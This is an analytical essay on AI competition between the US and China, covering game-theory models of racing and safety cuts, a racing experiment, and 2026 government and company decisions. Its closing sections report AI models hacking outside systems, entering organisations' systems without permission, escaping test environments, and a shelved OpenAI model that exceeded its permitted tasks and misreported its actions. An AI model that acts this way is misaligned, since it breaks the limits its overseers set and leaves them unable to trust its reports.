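This is what we would expect if self-improvement were widening the American lead, as CFR suggested in the spring it might be. Other explanations include export controls and a crackdown on distillation, both cited in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). A few weeks of releases are too little evidence to separate these causes, and one strong Chinese model could reverse the trend.

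### What a six-month lag is worth

METR's measure can be used to translate a lag in time roughly into a gap in ability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer six months behind is 1.67 doublings behind, which is a factor of about 3.2. When the leader's model can complete tasks that take a person 27 hours, the follower's can complete tasks that take about eight and a half. A four-month lag would give a factor of 2.2, and an eight-month lag 4.7. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to 1.8 months, a six-month lag would give a factor of 10.

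The ratio between time horizons is more reliable than their values in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying METR's analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But equal ratios do not always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This distortion is greatest between 2 and 30 minutes, and the best models are now well past that range.

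A factor of 3.2 does not make a country's economy 3.2 times as productive. An engineer with the weaker model can often still finish a 27-hour job by splitting it into four parts and checking each one, though this takes some extra time. The benefit to the economy also depends on how many companies use AI and how many copies they have the chips to run.

Military power is also hard to infer from the number. Ukrainian drones can lock on to a moving target using a small onboard computer, and Späth reports that in April 2026 Ukraine's army took an enemy position using only unmanned machines. Neither required the best model in the world. Anthropic replies that a government could deploy a new ability, such as coordinating swarms of drones, within weeks. That is plausible for software if the army already has the drones.

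The lag matters most when a task is hard to split and partial success is worth little. Breaking into a well-defended network is one such task, because an attacker who completes four of the five necessary steps still doesn't get in. In July UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot significantly below the best cyber-capable models. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. In October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, so even a large difference in capability may last only half a year.

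### What would settle the question

The first thing to watch is how many months Chinese models lag behind the leaders. If AI takes over most AI research and the lag grows from seven months to 12 and then 18 on the same test, followers are failing to repeat the leaders' steps. A lag that stays near seven months would support Huang's view, even if the gap in scores grew.

Another useful piece of evidence would be how Chinese developers fare without American models to copy. If they kept pace after American companies had blocked distillation and held back their best systems, secrecy could not secure a lasting lead. Falling behind quickly would mean that much of their present strength came from copying. It would also help to know whether research inside the leading companies keeps speeding up when the supply of chips does not, and whether AI becomes good at choosing what to study.

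Even a growing lead would be decisive only if the leader could use it to do something the rival could not undo in time. For example, a new American model might be able to break into most Chinese networks. If China could repair them within weeks using older models, the United States would gain only a brief opportunity for espionage. But a six-month lead would be decisive if China needed an equally good model to make the repairs and the United States could use those months to stop China from building one.

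## How models of a race predict cuts in safety

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to take precautions. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a leader would do so. Their models are too simple to forecast what the United States or China will do, but they show which assumptions lead to cuts in safety and how the policy advice depends on those assumptions.

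### The basic model

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

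A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

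1. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower stays behind, the follower gets (1 − e)s on average.
2. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and gets about s − Δ on average.
3. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.
4. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model with the same payoffs and reaches the same formula.

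With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower then gets 0.2 whether it stays behind or overtakes. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower would get 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake. If e rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 20%.

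The same formula supports both widening the lead and reducing enmity. Starting from the 60% case, doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers the risk to 20%. But export controls that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the risk at 60%. Supporters of export controls therefore have to show that the controls increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

The model can also be used to test Amodei's rule that a slowdown should last no longer than the lead. Suppose complete safety would take 20 months, so a lead of 0.2 is four months. With e = 1, the follower takes no precautions, and the leader can spend exactly its four-month lead on safety. With e = 0.5, the follower also spends four months on safety, so the leader can spend eight. Amodei's rule therefore fits the most hostile case, and a leader facing a less hostile rival could slow down for longer.

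More teams usually mean more risk, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. If e = 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But when everyone knows the ranking, the risk depends only on the gap between the best two, so a national programme well behind the frontier, as most are, would not change it.

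Bova and colleagues show that a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profit, can lower enmity by sharing the prize. If the winner gives half away, and every team values the donations as much as its own profits, e falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk falls from 60% to 20%. If the teams value donations only 60% as much, the risk falls to 36%. The clause's weakness is enforcement, because a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world may be able to ignore its promise.

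### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can be safer if they know less about capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows its rival's. A team that discovers it is almost level with its rival has a strong reason to cut safety, because a small cut could decide the race.

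In this model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a better score only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, so the original model is an extreme case of the new one.

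More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether a race is safer when states know each other's strength. A state that learns it is far behind competes less, but two states that learn they are closely matched cut safety sharply. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge of each state's strength makes the race safer when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

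The atomic bomb has been used to illustrate the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. They then spent far more on building the bomb, and less on safety in proportion. The example fits the model, but the war would probably have made the Americans hurry anyway.

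Public tests of AI models show each side roughly how close the other is, though secret models make this harder to judge. If developers are right that more compute reliably produces better models, the race is also fairly decisive, and knowing a rival's position does the most harm in a decisive race.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the loser may run dangerous tests before the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when either state can cause a disaster, each takes less care, because part of the benefit of its care goes to its rival if the rival wins. If both states' precautions count equally, e is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses only 55% as much safety as in the basic model. A democracy will cut safety further if it faces an autocracy that minds a disaster less.

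### When safer technology adds risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Either state's deployment can cause a disaster that harms both.

Making the most powerful version safer can then make the race more dangerous, an effect economists call risk compensation. In one example, with e at 0.3, a leader faces a follower that knows less. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both players always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the follower holds off while it is behind. Above 20%, the leader holds off too, and if the follower catches up, both deploy the weaker version. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16%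 would therefore lead both players to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back.

Once both players are deploying the powerful version anyway, further safety improvements make the race safer. When enmity is higher, players deploy it even at greater risk, so safety research is more likely to help. If the United States shared its safety research with China, as some have proposed, better safeguards would probably be a clear gain for the very capable models that developers in both countries already release. Risk compensation is a greater danger for systems that both governments have so far been afraid to use, such as fully autonomous weapons.

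Stafford and colleagues also find that a wider lead is not always safer. A follower with little chance of winning gives up, while one that has caught up can compete more carefully because it understands the technology better. The most dangerous follower is behind and hostile but still capable enough to win by taking risks. If Chinese developers are only months behind, a moderate increase in the American lead could put China in that position, while a very large one might persuade it to stop competing. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that other countries should help a follower catch up. Reducing enmity may work better, and it never raises the risk in their model.

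### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, but real competitors watch each other and adjust. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds in which players tend to copy strategies that have paid off. Skipping precautions makes a player v times as fast, but brings a probability p of losing everything.

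In a short race for a large prize, the players as a group do better with precautions if p is above 1 − 1/v. But a player who skips them can take the whole prize from a careful one, so most players skip them until p reaches 1 − 1/(3v). If skipping precautions makes a player 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed between them, where most players skip precautions even though the group would do better with them. They think regulation could do harm below 33%, but they measure welfare by the players' own gains, which takes little account of the risk to everybody else. In a long race, players care more about their regular income than the distant prize, and careful players tend to do better if disaster or getting caught is likely enough.

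The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study when a firm would stop development altogether. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading technology advances. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm will continue. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

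If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop once one does. The first firm to stop knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. If the firms learn of a stop only after a long delay, both may race until a disaster happens, because neither expects the other to respond in time.

The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival is the type that never stops, whatever the risk. If trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. At a middle level of trust, they may stop early or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm at the middle level, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

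In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down AI development and speed it up again. The level of AI capability that the world can safely handle rises at a constant rate g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. Disaster is a risk only when the most capable AI exceeds that level. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

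Slowing to the safety limit means giving up a share 1 − g of top speed. If both firms slow down, each loses profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. When the risk of disaster per unit of time is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. When it is above (1 − g)α, racing at top speed forever is no longer in their interest, but pacing is. In between, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

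When α = 2 and β = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the firms' top speed, but only 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at 90% of top speed. Faster safety work therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less by waiting for it. Stafford and colleagues consider a different kind of safety research, which makes a dangerous version less dangerous to deploy now, so their result does not conflict with this one.

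Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide a new model can build a larger lead before its rival responds. When the risk is between the two thresholds, pacing may last only if firms can't hide models for long. This is a good argument for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei wants to do, because much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic was visible only in models it had not released. Armstrong and colleagues seem to favour secrecy because a firm may cut safety if it knows that a rival is nearly as strong. Fudenberg and Koh seem to favour openness because knowing that a rival has slowed down makes it easier for a firm to do the same.

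### How much of the haste comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up the most dangerous period of AI development, from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. In the main example, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the speed that is best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

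Gan identifies two reasons for the extra speed. Each company wants to win the commercial prize, and each ignores the part of the risk that falls on the others. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the added chance of catastrophe, or 44% if the chance at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that each company would choose to put half its compute into making AI more capable, which partly builds in the finding that competition matters most. The comparison between policies is more useful. Making every company spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%, because the companies still hurry.

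Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, audits can lower the risk by getting companies to do more safety work but do not slow the race.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

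Roussel and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence can serve each country's own interests. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins, based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing country wins. C is the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely, so C = 2 means the harm is twice as large as the benefit.

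The formulas in their appendix give exact conditions. In one case, two countries are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on their scale). If C is below about 1.6, each country races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

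A smaller prize for the winner makes a moratorium easier. If the loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to be worthwhile.

A capability gap makes a moratorium harder to agree on, even though it made the race safer in Armstrong's model. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses regardless of what the follower does once C is above about 1.4, but the follower races unless C is above about 3.6.

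In this model's moratorium, both countries pause but one still wins, so the payoffs fit a slow and perfectly safe race better than a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both countries consider losing control equally bad. They leave out how each country would check on the other, which models of verified pauses cover.

If a government accepted the 15% figure and thought losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, it would pause on its own in the equal case. Neither Washington nor Beijing has paused. Their leaders may think the risk is much lower, or they may not weigh it this way.

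### Conditions for racing and restraint

| Model | Racing or cuts in safety | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The lead is smaller than e | The lead is at least as large as e |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Small advantages decide the race, and rivals know they are close | Luck matters a lot, or rivals know they are far apart |
| Stafford and colleagues | The follower is hostile, behind and still able to win | Enmity is low, or the technology is too dangerous to deploy |
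| Han and colleagues | The race is short, and p is below 1 − 1/(3v) | p is higher, or the race is long and carelessness is likely to be costly |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Trust is low, or news of a stop travels slowly | Trust is high and each firm quickly sees the other stop, once risk exceeds the gain |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Risk is below (1 − g)(α − β) | Risk is above (1 − g)α |
| Gan | Each company chooses its own speed | One speed limit binds every company |
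| Roussel and colleagues, equal countries | C is below 1.6 | C is above 8.9, or above 1.6 with trust |

Nobody has measured e for the United States and China, and nobody knows how much a month of delay would improve safety. The models also treat each state or company as a single rational player, though officials and executives may disagree, misjudge the risk or care about the next election. Laboratory experiments with people in simulated races can test some of these assumptions.

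### What the models leave out about misuse

Nearly all of these models are about accidents or loss of control, where the harm depends on how careful the developer was. Stafford and colleagues count a weapon falling into terrorists' hands as a disaster, and they note that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons built by the US government. But they give each deployment a single probability of disaster and do not model who gets the technology afterwards.

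The risk of misuse depends on every developer whose model could help with an attack, not only on the winner of the race. A terrorist who cannot get the best model may be able to use one that is six months older. Suppose five developers build models capable of helping with an attack, and each has an independent 10% chance of letting a terrorist group use its model. The chance that the group gets help from at least one of them is 41%.

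Developers may also have less reason to prevent misuse. In Armstrong's model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, which is the only reason teams take precautions. A fraud or an attack on a foreign hospital may do the developer very little harm. If misuse left each team with 80% of what it would otherwise have got, the follower in the example with a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5 would gain by overtaking whenever it could. The leader would have to cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of serious misuse would rise from 60% to 80%.

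These models only partly cover misuse by states, so it needs to be analyzed separately. The enmity term can include a government's fear of what a rival would do with powerful AI, but it leaves out what the winner might do to its own citizens or to a third country. In most of these models, a perfectly controllable AI counts as completely safe, even if its owner uses it for repression.

Leaving misuse out of a model can reverse the policy advice drawn from it. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow down to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, because none could get ahead. But the model covers only the risk from misaligned AI. Publishing everything would also give the discoveries to criminals and hostile governments, and Gan notes that published findings reach foreign rivals.

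A model of misuse would need to include who can use a dangerous capability at each date, how many of them want to cause harm, how much the AI adds to what they could do without it, and how quickly defenders respond. A lead would then matter partly because it gives defenders time to prepare. In cybersecurity, they would have about six or seven months if open-weight models stay that far behind.

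## What people, companies and governments do under competitive pressure

The formal models predict that developers take less care when a race is close and the rivals are hostile. Nobody can observe how developers would have behaved over the past few years without a race, so the evidence comes from an experiment in which volunteers raced for small prizes, and from decisions that companies and governments explained in public.

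### An experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online, paired them, and asked each to represent a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's earlier moves. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

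An unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more in that round than a safe one, whatever the rival did. But a winning or tied player might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

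The researchers preregistered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players in the 90% group to be more careful than those in the 60% group. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that player took risks in the race. Neither prediction held among the 338 players in the main analysis. In both groups, 56% of moves were unsafe, and players' choices between gambles did not predict how often they took risks in the race.

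The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these results, and its share of unsafe moves was higher, at 64%. Some of that increase may be due to differences in who took part, since 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, one unsafe move is enough to win outright if the rival always plays safe. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 if both always play safe. In Armstrong's model, too, a follower gains most by being only slightly less careful than the leader.

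### What the players responded to

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. This kind of exploratory analysis is less reliable because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look meaningful by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to make an unsafe move if a rival had just made one. The odds were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of about 0.6 in the regressions), so a player who would otherwise have taken the risk half the time would take it about 65% of the time. In the preregistered model, the effect was smaller (a coefficient of 0.28) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

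The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. The researchers ran two full versions of their regression, one of which accounted for each player's first move. Players who were ahead took fewer risks in both versions, but the effect was statistically significant only in the version that accounted for the first move. It also applied only when both players had just played safe. If a player had just taken a risk and the rival had not, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more risk-taking.

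The rules of the game could produce some of this effect even if players did not fear losing. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up can collect the extra 1.4 units every round at no risk. A company that trails in AI still faces risk, because its model can cause an accident whether or not a rival has a better one.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. When the maximum risk is 10%, the most successful strategy is to take the risk every time. At 60%, it is to start with an unsafe move and then copy the rival, and at 90%, to start with a safe move and then copy. The model best fits the observed behaviour when its players copy success only loosely and often switch strategy at random. If people do copy their rivals, visible caution could spread as easily as recklessness, which is a reason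 to let rivals see each other's precautions.

These results are weak evidence about how states behave. The players were individuals who spent about 20 minutes playing the role of companies in a game with a £2 prize. Governments have advisers and voters, can negotiate with each other, and often do not know what the other side has done. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

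The most serious gap is that every player had a rival. The experiment had no comparison group of people who developed their technology alone, so it can show how people react to a rival's moves, but not that having a rival makes them less careful. Older experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, suggest that it can, especially when a player is unlikely to win or the winner takes most of the prize, though the effect varies a good deal with the rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, helped to fund the new study.

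### Governments after 2024

Governments became much less cautious about AI in their joint statements after 2024. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the G7's statement on AI from its 2025 summit does not contain the word "safety". In 2023 the G7 had drawn up a code of conduct that asked developers to test their models for biological threats. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, and the United States also gave its institute the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

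Officials gave different reasons in different places. NATO's 2025 plan for adopting new technology said the alliance had to "win the technology adoption race" and accept some risks to do so, which points to foreign military rivals. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that restrictions would paralyse a promising technology, an argument that does not depend on competition with China.

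Kraus finds that the Trump administration has several motives besides competition with China. The administration resents European rules and fines that cost American technology companies money, and it distrusts international agreements in general. Some Republicans also suspect that "AI safety" is a cover for left-wing social policy.

The Biden administration also saw China as a rival and tightened controls on chip exports to hold it back. Yet it promoted the first major UN resolution on AI, which China supported, and reached an understanding with Xi Jinping on limiting AI's role in nuclear decisions. So competition with China does not by itself make a government lose interest in safety. Competition may still have contributed to the change in 2025, when the success of DeepSeek's R1 model made the two countries look much closer in AI.

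France changed its position on regulating general-purpose AI models before Trump's return. It had proposed that the EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, should cover them. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models and arguing for self-regulation, so that European companies could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". In the meantime, ChatGPT had come out and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

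The French government's stated reason was national and Mistral's was commercial, but both wanted to protect the company from stronger foreign competitors, most of them American. The desire for technological sovereignty can therefore weaken safety rules even when the competing countries are allies.

The EU later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which covers uses such as hiring and policing. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. When the European Commission proposed the change, it attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards that companies needed in order to comply, rather than to competition with a rival.

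Competition was still part of the background. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in applying the Act, and the US government had lobbied against it. Kraus quotes the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, who noticed Europeans at the 2025 Munich Security Conference worrying that regulation might leave them "further and further behind". But the lack of ready standards could have caused a delay on its own, and the postponed duties have little to do with whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

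### When governments became more careful

The June 2026 US order on AI "innovation and security" aimed partly to keep American technology from foreign adversaries. It also set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most capable models up to 30 days before their release, as an analysis in Lawfare explains. Later that month, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models through an order that barred foreigners from using them.

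In these cases, the government held models back because it feared foreign rivals and criminals. An official who sees a new model as a possible weapon has a reason to inspect it before anyone else can use it. The government could also use early access to learn what a model can do before other countries find out, so such access does not necessarily reflect concern for public safety.

President Trump was much less willing to slow AI development. On 26 September 2026, just after a three-day summit with Xi, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He explained that "we're leading China by a lot" and that the country intended to keep its lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Of the decisions discussed here, this is the clearest case of a leader naming a foreign rival as the reason not to be more careful.

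Trump cited the size of the American lead as a reason to keep developing AI, while Amodei sees a lead as time to work on safety. Trump also compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he considers a hoax. A president who thinks the danger is invented would have no reason to slow down even if China stopped competing, so competition with China may not be Trump's deciding reason.

### What companies gave up

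In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. The commitment bound Anthropic even if its competitors carried on, so dropping it made the company's caution depend more on theirs. The Next Web reported that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited the decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

Amodei explained in November why he opposes stopping AI development. His first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He added that AI will bring great benefits and that he thinks it can be built safely. In the same essay, he wrote that commercial competition leads developers to cut corners, and he called this race to the bottom "very real". Competition with foreign governments or with other companies could have led Anthropic to drop its commitment in February,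 but the November essay does not establish which did.

OpenAI showed a more direct sign of carelessness in 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The company was releasing products very quickly at the time of the report. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

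Commercial pressure is the obvious explanation for such a schedule, since OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same customers and investors. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic described a path to more than $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus. In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But fast releases do not prove that a company has reduced its testing, because a larger staff with better tools can test more models in the same time.

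### What companies held back

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said more specifically that the model did worse than the previous one on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and whether it reported its actions truthfully.

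OpenAI did not mention any rival when it explained its decision. The decision is good evidence that a company facing fierce competition will sometimes hold back a finished product, even when its closest competitors have not agreed to do the same.

But caution cost OpenAI fairly little in this case. The company was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Business customers would also have disliked a model that exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same choice. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that did exactly what they asked, but that also gave useful help to people planning an attack. The developer would then have to give up revenue to prevent misuse from harming outsiders.

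OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public. Basu reports that Sam Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might protect those decisions from shareholders who want faster growth. It might also suit OpenAI because the company had just received very bad publicity and could still raise money privately.

Anthropic also announced a delay at the end of November. It postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (getting the model to act as its developers intend). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and the stated reason again had nothing to do with a rival. The company also began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

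Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Some gap is to be expected, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. The model relies on many uncertain assumptions, but its estimate suggests that the length of an announced pause is a poor measure of caution.

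In his essay, Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few people do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media.

This mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose their employer, but the evidence for it is a claim by a chief executive who benefits if people believe it. The mechanism should work best for practices that are easy to see and involve little sacrifice. A competitor can copy a published safety report to win over a recruit, but it has much more to lose by copying a long delay.

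### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits its six signatories, all American companies, to the same safety promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it calls for:

1. Each company monitors what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
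2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

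None of the signatories' public reasons was about a rival. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "Safety is how trust is earned". The timing supports these reasons, since the accord followed a series of incidents. Mascellino counts four in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and both Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

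The accord also appealed to the White House because a voluntary agreement let the president respond to the incidents three days after he had ruled out slowing AI development. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) notes that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

The accord somewhat supports the idea that commercial competition discourages precautions. If each company fears losing ground to the other five, a promise they all make together is easier to accept than one made alone. The American companies signed even though no Chinese company did. But this is a weak test of how much they fear China. The accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so companies could sign it without giving a Chinese competitor much of an advantage.

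### Telling national from commercial rivalry

The remedy depends on why developers hurry. If American companies mainly fear one another, Congress could slow them all down with a single law. If they or their government mainly fear China, such a law would leave that fear in place, and the United States would need an agreement with China or a much longer lead. If the companies would hurry even without rivals, because they want revenue sooner or think the danger is exaggerated, a law or treaty could still restrain them but would not remove their motive.

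Public explanations are a poor guide to motives. A company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to talk to Congress about China, and one that has just had a security failure has a reason to talk about trust. In the cases above, people usually named a foreign rival when they defended speed but mostly named no rival when they defended caution, except where the government was keeping technology from foreigners. That pattern could reflect their motives, or only which arguments sound respectable.

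Testing and release dates would be better evidence of whether commercial competition or competition with China leads developers to shorten their tests. Developers know how many days they spent testing each model and when they changed a planned release. If OpenAI regularly shortened its tests after a launch by Anthropic or Google but not after one by DeepSeek or Moonshot, commercial competition would be the more likely cause. The opposite pattern would suggest that competition with China was. Researchers would have to account for the greater threat that American launches usually pose to OpenAI's sales.

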